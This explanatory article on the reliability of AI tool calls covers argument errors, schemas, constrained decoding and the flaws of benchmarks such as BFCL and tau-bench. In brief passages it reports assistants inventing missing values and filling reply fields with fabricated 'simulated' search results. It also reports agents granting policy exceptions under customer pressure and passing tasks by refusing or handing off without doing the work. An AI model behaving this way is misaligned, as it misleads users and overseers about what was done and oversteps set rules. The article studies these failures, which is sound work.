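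The same error occurs in conversations. Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ToolCritic*, found that Claude 3 Sonnet's most common mistake in dialogues with a simulated booking service was to call a skill before it had all the information it needed. In their example, a user asks for a bus from Vancouver to Seattle without giving a date. The assistant searches for 15 March and reports the first departure. A user who doesn't notice the date may book the ticket.

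These tests all used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how often the latest models guess. Developers now train models directly on requests with missing values. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) describes a method in which a language model rewrites a complete request with one value missing, then writes the assistant's question and the user's reply. A quality check looks for calls with invented or placeholder arguments. Such training could reduce guessing, but it could also make assistants ask too many questions, such as asking Leo's colleague for a meeting title.

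### Values in the wrong language

A user who writes in Chinese may write Leo's name as 里奥. If the model copies those characters into `search_contacts` and the address book lists him only as "Leo", the search finds nobody.

*Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam et al., 2026) measured this error by translating requests from the Berkeley benchmark into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo while leaving the skills and expected values in English. The 13 models tested, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, made far more errors in all three languages. In most cases the model had picked the right skill and understood the request, but had copied a value in the user's language. This was most common in Chinese and least common in Igbo, where the models more often misunderstood the request. When the expected values were left in English within the translated requests, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B made fewer errors than with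 full translation, and sometimes no more than in English.

The team tried three repairs. Telling the models to write all values in English helped, but they didn't always do it. Translating the finished arguments helped more, and translating the whole request first usually worked best, because the translator could see the context. None brought the results back up to the English level. Part of the remaining gap comes from the scoring, which requires an exact match, so a translation that turns a "queen-size bed" into a "large bed" counts as a failure. A search engine might accept either phrase, but a database lookup probably wouldn't. For Igbo, the repairs helped little and sometimes made the results worse.

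Models also make the opposite error, translating values that a service expects in the user's language. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) studied this error in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*. For example, a user orders food in Spanish and the model sends the dish names in English. Fine-tuning on correct Spanish calls removed much of the error, and reinforcement learning with a reward for the right language added only modest gains. The researchers picked their 832 training and test examples partly because a model had already made this mistake on them, so the study doesn't show how common it is.

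A single booking can need both rules. A Chinese-speaking user would want the event's title in Chinese, but the search has to use the address book's spelling. An instruction to write every argument in English would fix the search but put the title in the wrong language, so each parameter's description should give its own language rule. The descriptions themselves should probably all be in one language. In *SEATauBench* (2026), average success on a single attempt fell from 68% to 55% as the researchers moved from English-only skill descriptions to a mixture of five languages. Most of the drop came at the first step, when they translated three skills into Thai.

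### Rules that a schema states poorly

Anthropic illustrates the limits of schemas with a skill that creates support tickets. The schema defines the due date and the reporter's ID as strings, but doesn't specify the date format or whether the ID should look like "12345" or "USR-12345". It also doesn't specify when to include the reporter's contact details, or how the escalation level and response time should depend on the ticket's priority. Patterns and if-then rules could settle some of these questions.

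A schema rule cannot refer to the result of another call, however, because a validator checks each call's arguments separately. In the calendar library, `start_time` should be one of the times that `find_free_slots` returned for the same date, length and guest. Suppose the assistant has found that Leo is free at 14:00 for thirty minutes, and the user says "actually, make it an hour". The model should search again. If it only changes `duration_minutes` to 60, the call is still schema-valid, but the meeting may overlap with Leo's 14:30 appointment.

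To avoid this problem, `find_free_slots` could return a single id for each combination of date, time, length and guest, and `create_event` could take that id and a title. The model would then copy one value instead of four, and it would have to search again to change the length.

### What helps, and by how much

**Clearer names, types and descriptions.** The evidence is mostly about harm from bad documentation, since Xiong and colleagues tested the effect of making it worse but not of improving it. Their results suggest that developers should check the declared types first. Consistent names also matter. Taktasheva and Dalton found that Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model confused similar names in half of the outputs they checked. For example, it wrote `city`, which belongs to the restaurant skill, where the travel skill expects `location`. The calendar library is also inconsistent, calling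 a contact's id `attendee_id` in two skills and `recipient_id` in a third. Enums rule out unlisted values such as "half an hour", but none of these studies measured how much enums help a model choose among the listed values.

**Example inputs.** Developers can attach sample calls to a skill's definition. In Anthropic's internal tests, this raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%, but the company doesn't describe the tasks. It expects little benefit for skills with one obvious parameter. Examples are useful for conventions that are tedious to describe. For instance, two examples for `create_event`, one with a guest and one without, would show when to leave out `attendee_id`. Anthropic's API accepts only examples that satisfy the skill's schema, which prevents them from showing an invalid format. The company recommends one to five examples per skill, with realistic values, but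 Anthropic's *Choosing a model* tells developers to get the description right first.

Xiong and colleagues observed that examples supplied values missing from a request. This is useful for a format or a harmless default, but it could also encourage guessing. An assistant that has no id might copy `c_017` from an example and invite Ana Ruiz by mistake.

**Checks before execution.** Hamad and colleagues trained a small model, ToolCritic, to read an assistant's reply before it reached the user and to name and explain any error. The assistant could then revise its reply once. The table shows the share of conversations in which the assistant made every necessary call correctly and took no unnecessary action.

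| Check on each reply | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 7.4% |
| The assistant reviews its own reply | 16.6% | 6.3% |
| ToolCritic names the type of error | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| ToolCritic names and explains the error | 27.9% | 10.6% |

The explanation mattered more than the label for both models, presumably because "wrong required argument" doesn't identify which argument to change. Llama 3.1 70B also did best with the explanation, but its results varied too much between runs to be strong evidence. All of these success rates are low, and the assistants date from 2024, so the size of the gain may not carry over to newer models. The check also requires an extra model call for every reply and covers only the 40 skills in ToolCritic's training data. On the team's synthetic test data, about one in five of its warnings were false alarms.

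An ordinary program can do part of this job with less computation. Before it books anything, the calendar program can check that `c_031` exists, that the date is in the future and that Leo is free. When a check fails, it can return a specific message, such as "40 is not allowed; choose 15, 30, 45, 60 or 90 minutes" instead of "invalid input". These checks can't determine whether "next Tuesday" meant the 8th or the 15th if Leo is free on both days. Only the user knows that, so the assistant could ask "Tuesday 15 December at 14:00?" before it calls `create_event`.

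## Does forcing the output to match the schema make the call correct?

The checks described so far run after the model has written a call. Constrained decoding works during generation, blocking every token that would break the schema. A finished call therefore always matches the schema, but its content may still be wrong. In some tests on small models the content improved, in others it stayed the same, and in one calendar test the share of correct calls fell by almost half.

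### How the mask works

Before generation starts, a program called a grammar engine turns the schema into rules that determine what may follow any partial output. The simplest form is a finite automaton, a set of states joined by arrows, where each arrow carries a piece of text. An output is valid if its text follows the arrows from the start state to an end state. The rest happens once per token:

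1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The engine looks up its current state and finds the tokens that can follow.
3. The serving software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. The software picks one of the allowed tokens, and the engine moves to the next state.

If *A* is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token *t* is

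$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)}$$

Forcing the output to match the schema restricts the model more at some positions than at others. The table shows this for a call to `create_event` by a model that writes numbers one digit at a time.

| The model has just written | What may come next |
|---|---|
| `"duration_minutes": ` | 1, 3, 4, 6 or 9, the first digits of the permitted lengths |
| `"duration_minutes": 3` | 0 |
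| `"start_time": "` | Almost any text |

The mask rules out "half an hour" as a duration and an invented parameter such as `end_time`. It doesn't help with the start time, because the schema accepts any string there.

The same formula applies to the choice of skill. Suppose a user asks the calendar assistant what Leo said at the last meeting, which none of the five skills can answer. The model gives "no tool" a probability of 0.6, `create_event` 0.3 and `find_free_slots` 0.1. If the grammar allows only the names of skills, "no tool" is removed and the probability of `create_event` rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. A harness that always takes the most probable option would then book a meeting instead of answering in words. In the product formula, this grammar sets P(call) to 1, as OpenAI's `required` setting does. If the grammar also allows "no tool", that option keeps its probability of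 0.6.

The mask also checks only one token at a time, which Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) call myopic in *The Format Tax*. Suppose the user wants to schedule a 100-minute workshop, a length the calendar library doesn't allow. The probabilities in the first column are invented.

| Duration | Without a mask | Masked digit by digit | Rescaled over whole values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
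| 90 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.05 |

The first digit of 100 is legal because 15 also starts with 1. Once the model has written the 1, the only legal next digit is 5, so the workshop lasts 15 minutes. Rescaling over whole values would nearly always give 90, the closest permitted length. Nobody can calculate the last column exactly for long outputs, but several methods approximate it.

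A validator that ran after the call would have rejected 100 and listed the permitted lengths, and the assistant could then have asked the user. The mask produces no error, so neither the model nor the harness receives a signal that the request didn't fit.

### Engines and strict modes

Outlines and XGrammar are two widely used open-source engines. Outlines converts a schema into a regular expression and then into an automaton, while XGrammar uses a context-free grammar, which can also describe objects nested to any depth. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) timed both on five small models. XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4%. Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average, up to 19.5 seconds for the worst schema, and slowed generation by 9–13% on four of the five models. The slowdown can be larger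 on a busier server. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) found that vLLM's output speed fell by 5–21% when it served two 8-billion-parameter models with a JSON constraint.

Companies that host their own models offer the same technique as a setting. OpenAI's earlier JSON mode made valid JSON more likely but didn't make it match a particular schema. In August 2024 the company added a mode that does, which it announced in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*. In its current guide, *Structured outputs*, OpenAI promises that the model will not omit a required key or invent an enum value. The exceptions are when the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches the token limit before finishing its reply.

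Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a `strict` setting for individual skills, which guarantees that the arguments follow the schema and that the name belongs to a skill the model was offered. In its example, a booking skill takes the number of passengers as an integer. Without the setting, Claude might write "two" or "2" as a string for two passengers. The setting guarantees an integer but not the correct one, so a call for three passengers would also pass, although the guide says the call always contains the number 2.

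Both companies support only part of JSON Schema. The most detailed list of exclusions is in Microsoft's *Structured outputs*, which covers OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. It dates from late 2024, so some limits may have been lifted since. The list includes patterns, formats and length limits for strings, minimum and maximum values for numbers, and limits on the number of items in a list. A schema therefore could not use a pattern to force dates into the form YYYY-MM-DD. Anthropic's examples do use a date format.

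Every object in Microsoft's version also had to forbid additional properties, as `create_event` does. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Strict=True and Required Fields!*, a developer complains that strict mode also makes every parameter required. For `create_event`, the schema's author could list `attendee_id` as required but allow null as its value, so that the model writes either an id or null for every booking.

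Rules that a strict mode can't enforce during generation still need a check afterwards, like the validator in the Agentic AI Foundation's bank-transfer example.

### What a grammar repairs

Chavan gave the five models, which had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, 14 tasks such as extracting data from a receipt or calling functions. Without constraints, all of Qwen3-4B's outputs satisfied the schema, as did between 78.6% and 92.9% of the outputs from each of the other four models. With either engine, every model's outputs all did.

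The content scores improved too, mostly because the mask corrected the type of values that were otherwise right. On the receipt task, two models scored 0 because they wrote prices as strings, such as "4.98" instead of 4.98. They scored 1 when the mask forced them to write numbers. Across all tasks, XGrammar raised the smallest Llama model's content score from 0.771 to 0.986, above the 0.777 of an unconstrained model three times its size. However, there were only 14 tasks, and the gains in validity came from one to three tasks per model.

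One function-calling task needed two calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, made only the search, with or without a mask. The schema required at least one call, so the search alone satisfied it. The smallest Llama model, constrained by XGrammar, made both calls, but the body of its email was just a numbered list from 1 to 5 with no text. It still got full marks because Chavan's score checked only that the parameters were present.

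Verma tested calls on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which compares each call with an expected name and arguments. Each of the five runs used 40 requests.

| Model | Valid format, no constraint | Valid format, constrained | Correct calls, no constraint | Correct calls, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
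| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

Llama and Mistral gained nothing, as the formula predicts. If a model already puts nearly all its probability on legal tokens, the sum in the denominator is close to 1 and the mask changes almost nothing. For Qwen, 15.5% of calls became readable, but the share of correct calls rose by only 5.5 points. Verma's explanation is that the constraint recovered calls that had the right content but were badly formatted, though the published results don't show how individual calls changed between conditions.

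Constraints helped most with diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of their output at once instead of writing from left to right. Masking each position separately isn't enough for these models. Both "1." and ".1" are valid numbers, but combining the first character of ".1" with the second character of "1." gives "..", which isn't. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) instead calculate the probabilities of whole valid sequences at every step. On part of the Berkeley benchmark, this raised the accuracy of Dream-7B from 63.9% to 71.5% when the model always took its most probable output, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled at random.

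### Valid bookings of the wrong length

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested a task very close to the calendar example. The prompt gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the name of the skill and all the details of a meeting, and the model only had to put them into a JSON object with a title, date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. The prompt asked for JSON in both conditions, and in one of them a mask also enforced the schema. A program then checked every argument except the title.

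| Result for 200 requests | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Schema-valid | 200 | 200 |
| Correct | 183 (91.5%) | 96 (48.0%) |
| Only the duration wrong | 8 | 102 |
| Only the topic wrong | 7 | 0 |
| Several arguments wrong | 2 | 2 |

In one failure, the request was for 30 minutes with Leo, and the constrained model wrote 180 as the duration. Everything else in the call was right, so a calendar program would have booked a three-hour meeting.

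This result is hard to explain with the masking formula. The schema accepted any whole number from 1 upwards, so 30 was legal. Every unconstrained output was also schema-valid, and a mask that allows all of a model's preferred tokens shouldn't change what it writes. The engine probably blocked something that the validator accepts, such as a different field order or spacing, forcing the model to write text it rarely produces. Ray doesn't trace which tokens the engine blocked, so this is a guess. The calendar library's enum would have ruled out 180 but not 90.

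Ray also compared the two conditions on five kinds of short puzzle, using three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Enforcing the schema raised validity from 61.5% to 100% and lowered the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. Many of the lost answers had been in malformed JSON, which a program couldn't have used. The share of answers that were both right and usable fell from 12.0% to 11.0%.

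The share of outputs that satisfied the schema but were wrong rose much more, from 49.5% to 88.9%. A harness can retry when an output doesn't parse, but it can't detect these errors. The constraint's effect on accuracy also varied by model. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, became more accurate, while Qwen2.5-3B, tested separately on the same puzzles, fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

### Declining to call under a constraint

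A model also has to recognise when no skill fits. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested this with 200 user requests, each used twice, once with ten tools that included the right one and once with ten that didn't, where the right answer was "None". The grammar allowed "None" as well as the ten names, so the model could always decline, unlike in the example of Leo's last meeting.

The table compares constrained answers with free ones of up to 256 tokens, in percentage points.

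| Model | Language of the request | Correctly declining | Choosing the right tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Korean | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | English | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Korean | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | English | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Korean | +1.5 | +62.7 |

The smallest model declined correctly on 65.0% of the English requests when it could write freely and on 35.5% under the constraint. Averaged over both kinds of request and all six rows, the constraint still raised accuracy by 7.7 points, because the gains in choosing a tool outweighed the losses in declining. Whether that is a good trade depends on the skill, since an unnecessary `cancel_event` call deletes somebody's meeting, while an unnecessary weather lookup only wastes a second.

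One possible reason for the losses is that a model can decline in many ways, but the grammar accepts only one. In the earlier example, suppose "None" accounts for just 0.2 of the 0.6 for "no tool", and sentences such as "I can't look that up" account for the other 0.4. The mask removes those sentences, and the remaining 0.6 is rescaled to 1. "None" then has 0.33 and `create_event` has 0.5, so the model books a meeting even though the grammar allowed it to decline. Lee measured how much probability each model gave to forbidden first tokens. Below about half, this probability didn't predict the loss on a request, but above that the loss grew steeply. Lee did not preregister this analysis.

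A grammar also fixes both which tokens an answer may contain and where it stops. Lee separated these effects with a third condition, in which the model wrote freely but had to stop after one line. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered the rate of correct refusals by 20.0 points and the list of permitted names raised it by 19.5, so a simple before-and-after test would have found almost no effect. Of the 698 correct refusals that the list restored across all models, 545 replaced outputs with no readable answer. Lee concludes that the grammar made answers readable without improving the model's judgement.

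Much of the 4-billion-parameter model's large gain in choosing tools came from the one-line limit, which alone added 53.7 points in English. Lee counted any answer that named more than one tool as wrong, so long free answers that discussed the alternatives were probably marked wrong.

### A schema for the reply that prevents every call

Developers sometimes apply a schema to the model's final reply instead of its calls. For example, a calendar app might need each answer as a JSON object with the event's id and start time so that it can display a card. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that a reply schema can stop a model from calling tools at all. They had run into the problem in a working business assistant, which stopped searching for information once they turned on the schema.

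They gave seven models tasks that needed outside information, such as checking whether a company was legitimate. When the models had only tools, every model called one in every session. When they had both tools and a reply schema, the six open-weight models, which ranged from 20 to 397 billion parameters, never called a tool. GPT-5.4-mini still called tools every time.

This happens because Qwen starts a call with a marker that begins with an angle bracket, while a JSON reply has to begin with a brace. The engine therefore gives the marker a probability of zero at the first token, and every later token has to belong to the JSON object. Li and colleagues traced this through XGrammar in SGLang, a program for serving open models, and saw the same behaviour in vLLM. They traced only Qwen's format, but other model families also open their calls with markers that JSON doesn't allow.

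This explains why nothing they tried on the model's side helped. A reply schema with one to three fields blocked calls as completely as one with more than 20. Setting `tool_choice` to `required` made no difference. Fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples didn't help either, because training changes the model's probabilities and the mask then sets them to zero.

The models still had to fill in the reply. One returned empty lists, and another wrote "Simulated Web Search Results" in a field meant for a buyer's background. The calendar app would get a well-formatted card with an event id that doesn't exist in any calendar.

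The fix was to use two passes. In the first, the model calls tools with no schema on its reply, and in the second it writes the reply under the schema with the tools switched off. This restored calls in all sessions and kept every reply valid, but it required at least one more model call. Hosted services may not need this fix. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* states that developers can use a reply schema and strict skills in the same request.

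### The instruction or the enforcement?

Some of the accuracy loss attributed to masking may come from the prompt. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick compared answers with no required format, answers to a prompt that asks for a format, and answers to the same prompt with a grammar that enforces the format. They tested six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on maths, science and logic problems, using four formats including JSON. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. In 36 of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a clear loss, the loss appeared with the prompt alone.

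Verma ran a similar comparison on 200 school maths problems and found the opposite.

| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON helped two of the three models, while enforcing it lowered Llama's score by 25.3 points. The two studies' results conflict for Qwen3-8B, whose maths score fell by 9.1 points in the earlier study when it was only asked for JSON. The prompts, problems and schemas all differed, so developers should measure the effects of both asking for JSON and enforcing it on their own model.

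Neither comparison involved tool calls, and Lee and colleagues warn against applying theirs to function calling. A format like JSON only affects how the model writes an answer, but a grammar over skill names also determines which answers it can give. Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3 points in maths under a JSON grammar but none on Verma's function calls.

### Do larger models lose less?

Lee and colleagues also tested four commercial models. When the prompt asked for a format, the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano fell little or not at all, and often rose. Enforcing JSON also did little or no harm, with changes between −2.0 and +7.6 points on the three kinds of problem. The older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points on average when the prompt only asked for a format.

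Model size may not be the reason. The companies don't publish how large these models are, and all four are from their cheaper ranges. Training on JSON output is a likelier explanation. When a grammar forced GPT-5.4-nano to write its maths answers in XML, its accuracy fell by 59.4 points, often because the model filled the answer field with a placeholder instead of doing the calculation.

There is less evidence on how model size affects the results for tool calls. Under the schema constraint, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in Ray's calendar test did much worse, while Verma's models of 7 and 8 billion did no worse. In Lee's tests, the constraint harmed models' ability to decline a call much less at 4 billion parameters than at 0.6 billion. None of these studies compared a leading commercial model's calls with strict mode on and off. The blocked calls that Li and colleagues found did not depend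 on size, since the mask stopped a model of 397 billion parameters as completely as one of 20 billion.

### Reason first, constrain last

A model that has to start its JSON immediately can't reason first. Lee and colleagues tested two ways to let it do so, using the six open models of up to 32 billion parameters and no tool calls. In the first, the model answered freely and a second call put the answer into the required format. This clearly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and clearly worsened it in 2, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens. In the second, the model wrote out its reasoning before a formatted answer, which improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and worsened it in 11.

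Ray found the same pattern in a small test with four models and 20 puzzles of each kind. Models got 40.7% of answers right when they answered first and the answer was put into the schema afterwards, compared with 26.8% when the schema applied from the start. Adding a field for a short rationale to the schema gave 36.5%. Ray also lists a score of 91.5% for applying the schema afterwards on the calendar task, but a program got that score by reformatting the unconstrained answers, so it isn't a separate test of the model.

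A harness can get a similar effect in a single reply by switching the mask on only when the model opens a call. Lee and colleagues cite a method of this kind by Nguyen and others, in which the model reasons freely until a trigger activates the constraint. For the calendar assistant, this would not change P(call), so the model could still answer the question about Leo's last meeting in words. Once it opened a call, the mask would allow only the five skill names and legal arguments. The model would also have worked out that "next Tuesday" means the 15th before it had to write a date. This should avoid the forced calls in the worked example, but Ray's results give no reason to think it would have corrected the 180-minute meeting, where there was nothing to work out.

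## How reliable are tool calls over a whole task?

Booking a meeting with Leo takes three correct calls in a row, and moving a week of meetings could take twenty. A model that rarely gets a call wrong can still fail many tasks of that length.

### Grading one call

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which several of the earlier experiments used, mostly tests single calls. As Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, it checks the structure of a call instead of running it. A program parses the call into the skill's name, the parameter names and the values, then compares them with an answer key. For the second call in Leo's booking, the key could look like this:

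```json
{"find_free_slots": {"date": ["2026-12-15"], "duration_minutes": [30], "attendee_id": ["c_031"]}}
```

Each list holds the accepted values for one parameter. The key for `create_event` would have to list many titles to avoid rejecting reasonable ones.

This method takes few enough resources to cover thousands of functions. Some requests match none of the available functions, and the model passes those by calling none of them. According to *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026), the "live" categories use requests from real users, and the "parallel" categories require two or more independent calls in one reply.

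In longer tasks, different sequences of calls can reach the same result, so BFCL runs simulated functions in its multi-turn tasks and compares the resulting state with the expected one. The fourth version also tests web search, memory and sensitivity to format, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*. Patil and colleagues found that the best models of 2025 excelled at single calls but still had trouble with memory and long tasks.

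### Grading a whole conversation

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench* ("tau-bench"), put an agent to work in customer service for an online shop or an airline. The agent has a written policy and typed skills that read and change a database. A second language model plays the customer, following hidden instructions about what the customer wants. When the customer ends the conversation, a program computes the score:

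$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the expected one exactly, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required facts, such as the amount of a refund. Each factor is otherwise 0, so the agent gets no partial credit.

The agent can look things up in any order, since grading depends only on changes to the database. But each task must allow only one correct outcome. In a calendar version, the customer would have to give the event's exact title, because "Meeting with Leo" and "Leo catch-up" produce different databases. Yao and colleagues also point out that an agent could pass while breaking the policy, for example by processing a return without first getting the required confirmation.

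*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telephone support, where the simulated customer also has skills, such as switching off airplane mode, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. Models from 2025 scored about 20 points lower in this setup than when they controlled every skill themselves.

### Succeeding every time

An average score can't distinguish an agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks from one that solves every task 80% of the time. To separate them, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If the agent tries a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the unbiased estimate is

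$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of *k* attempts in which every attempt succeeded. For example, with four successes in five attempts, pass^1 is 0.8, pass^2 is 6/10, pass^3 is 4/10 and pass^5 is 0. Estimating pass^3 by raising 4/5 to the third power would give 0.51, but that shortcut gives results that are too high on average.

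For the two agents above, pass^8 is 80% for the first and 0.8⁸, or about 17%, for the second. Programmers often use pass@k instead, which is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts works. This suits code, because tests can pick out the working version. It is less suitable for a calendar assistant, because if the first attempt books the wrong Ana, the invitation has already been sent.

### The arithmetic of twenty calls

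If each call succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* calls succeed with probability $p^n$. At 98% per call, twenty calls all succeed 66.8% of the time. To finish 90% of twenty-call tasks, an agent would need about 99.5% of its calls to succeed.

Retries help when the agent learns that a call has failed. Let *d* be the share of failures that return an error, and suppose one retry succeeds with probability *p*. The success rate per step becomes

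$$p' = p + (1-p)\,d\,p$$

| Assumption, starting from 98% per call | Success per step | All 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 98.00% | 66.8% |
| 80% of failures return an error, one retry | 99.57% | 91.7% |
| 80% return an error, retries until the call works | 99.60% | 92.3% |
| 95% return an error, one retry | 99.86% | 97.3% |

One retry removes most of the failures that return an error. About 93% of the failures left in the second row are silent, meaning that the call ran but did the wrong thing. For example, a booking on the 8th instead of the 15th still returns an event id, so the mistake goes unnoticed until Leo misses the meeting. Because so few of the remaining failures return an error, further retries add only 0.6 points, while making more failures return an error adds 5.6.

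### Why real errors come together

Real errors are not independent, and this affects the two calculations in opposite ways. If the model misreads "next Tuesday" as the 8th, it searches that day and then books it, so one mistake produces two wrong calls. For the same error rate per call, clustered errors spoil fewer tasks than independent ones, so 66.8% is probably too low. Retries help less than calculated, because the agent often makes the same mistake again.

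On τ-bench in 2024, GPT-4o solved 61% of the shop tasks on average, and its pass^8, the chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts, was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. So it solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests to many model providers, has a *τ²-Bench* leaderboard that includes transcripts of repeated mistakes. In one, GPT-4o-mini tried to book a flight with payments that didn't add up to the ticket price. It sent the identical call dozens of times and got the same error each time, until the run reached its limit of 200 steps. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o are both old, but their transcripts show how a failed call can still make the whole task fail even when the skill returns an error.

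Calls can also fail together for reasons outside the model. If a server is down, every call to it fails, including retries. Liu and colleagues, who built MCPEvol-Bench, checked remote MCP servers every week for three months and found that the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

The error rate may also rise as a task goes on. In their review, Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks were placed within a longer history. The agents failed mostly by losing track of the goal or getting stuck in loops, even though the information they needed was still in the prompt.

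### Scores in 2026

The training studies described earlier showed a gap between single calls and whole tasks. Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B scored 75.3% on xLAM's single replies but 25.8 on τ²-bench, though the two tests differ in subject as well as length.

In October, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) published *J-tau*, which gives scores for much newer models. They translated the benchmark into Japanese, replaced American names and addresses with Japanese ones, and repaired faulty tasks and a scoring error. Each model attempted every task three times, and the table gives the average share solved.

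| Model | Airline | Shop | Telephone support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 83.0% | 90.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 78.9% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 83.3% | 85.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 49.3% | 35.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 24.0% | 6.7% | 33.6% |

The small models struggled partly because they were working in Japanese. In English, with the scoring corrected but the tasks left uncorrected, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 74.0%, 72.2% and 80.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.3%, 81.3% and 85.1% in English, close to its Japanese scores.

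These averages don't show how consistently a model solves the same task. Claude Fable 5's pass^5 on the airline tasks would be 61% if it had the same 90.7% chance on every task, and 90.7% if it always solved the same tasks. The true figure is between the two.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) measured pass^5 for 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the original airline tasks. The average was 20.8%, or 40.0% excluding tasks with errors. Older models such as GPT-4 Turbo pull this average down. Models with similar pass^5 could also fail in different ways. GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it granted policy exceptions about four times as often when customers pushed for them.

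GPT-4o solved about 35% of the airline tasks in 2024. Among models released in 2025, the best score on *TAU-bench Airline*, a Princeton leaderboard that used the original tasks, was 56%. The leaderboard deleted the results of one type of agent because that agent's examples included test tasks. Scores have risen since then, partly because models improved and partly because the benchmark was repaired.

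### How often the benchmarks are wrong

Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 original airline tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight gave the customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. The two averages imply a pass^5 of 1.6% on the faulty half. The researchers first checked tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they were more likely to find faults that lowered scores than faults that raised them.

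Yano and colleagues found that only about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were invalid, probably because the team started from a version that others had already corrected. Some tasks left out details such as which of several payment cards the customer preferred, so the agent had to guess. The repairs made the most difference for strong models. On the six repaired airline tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.8% in English before the repair and 77.8% in Japanese after it.

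The benchmark's original scoring favoured weak models. It treated an empty reply or malformed JSON as a technical fault, retried the attempt, and left it out of the average if the fault persisted. Qwen3.5-4B ended half of its 150 airline attempts with an empty reply and still scored 93.3%. The corrected scoring counted those attempts as failures, which lowered its score to 28.7%.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts read the records of 496 tasks and judged whether the agent had done what the user wanted. They disagreed with the official verdict on 40 of 200 BFCL tasks and 11 of 112 τ²-Bench tasks.

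In one τ²-Bench task, a customer cancelled two flights and asked what their other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the answer key required the text "1628", a total that included cancelled flights. In another task, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without making the returns. The agent passed because the task expected no change to the database. OpenRouter notes that, for the same reason, an agent that refused every request would pass any task where the right outcome is to change nothing.

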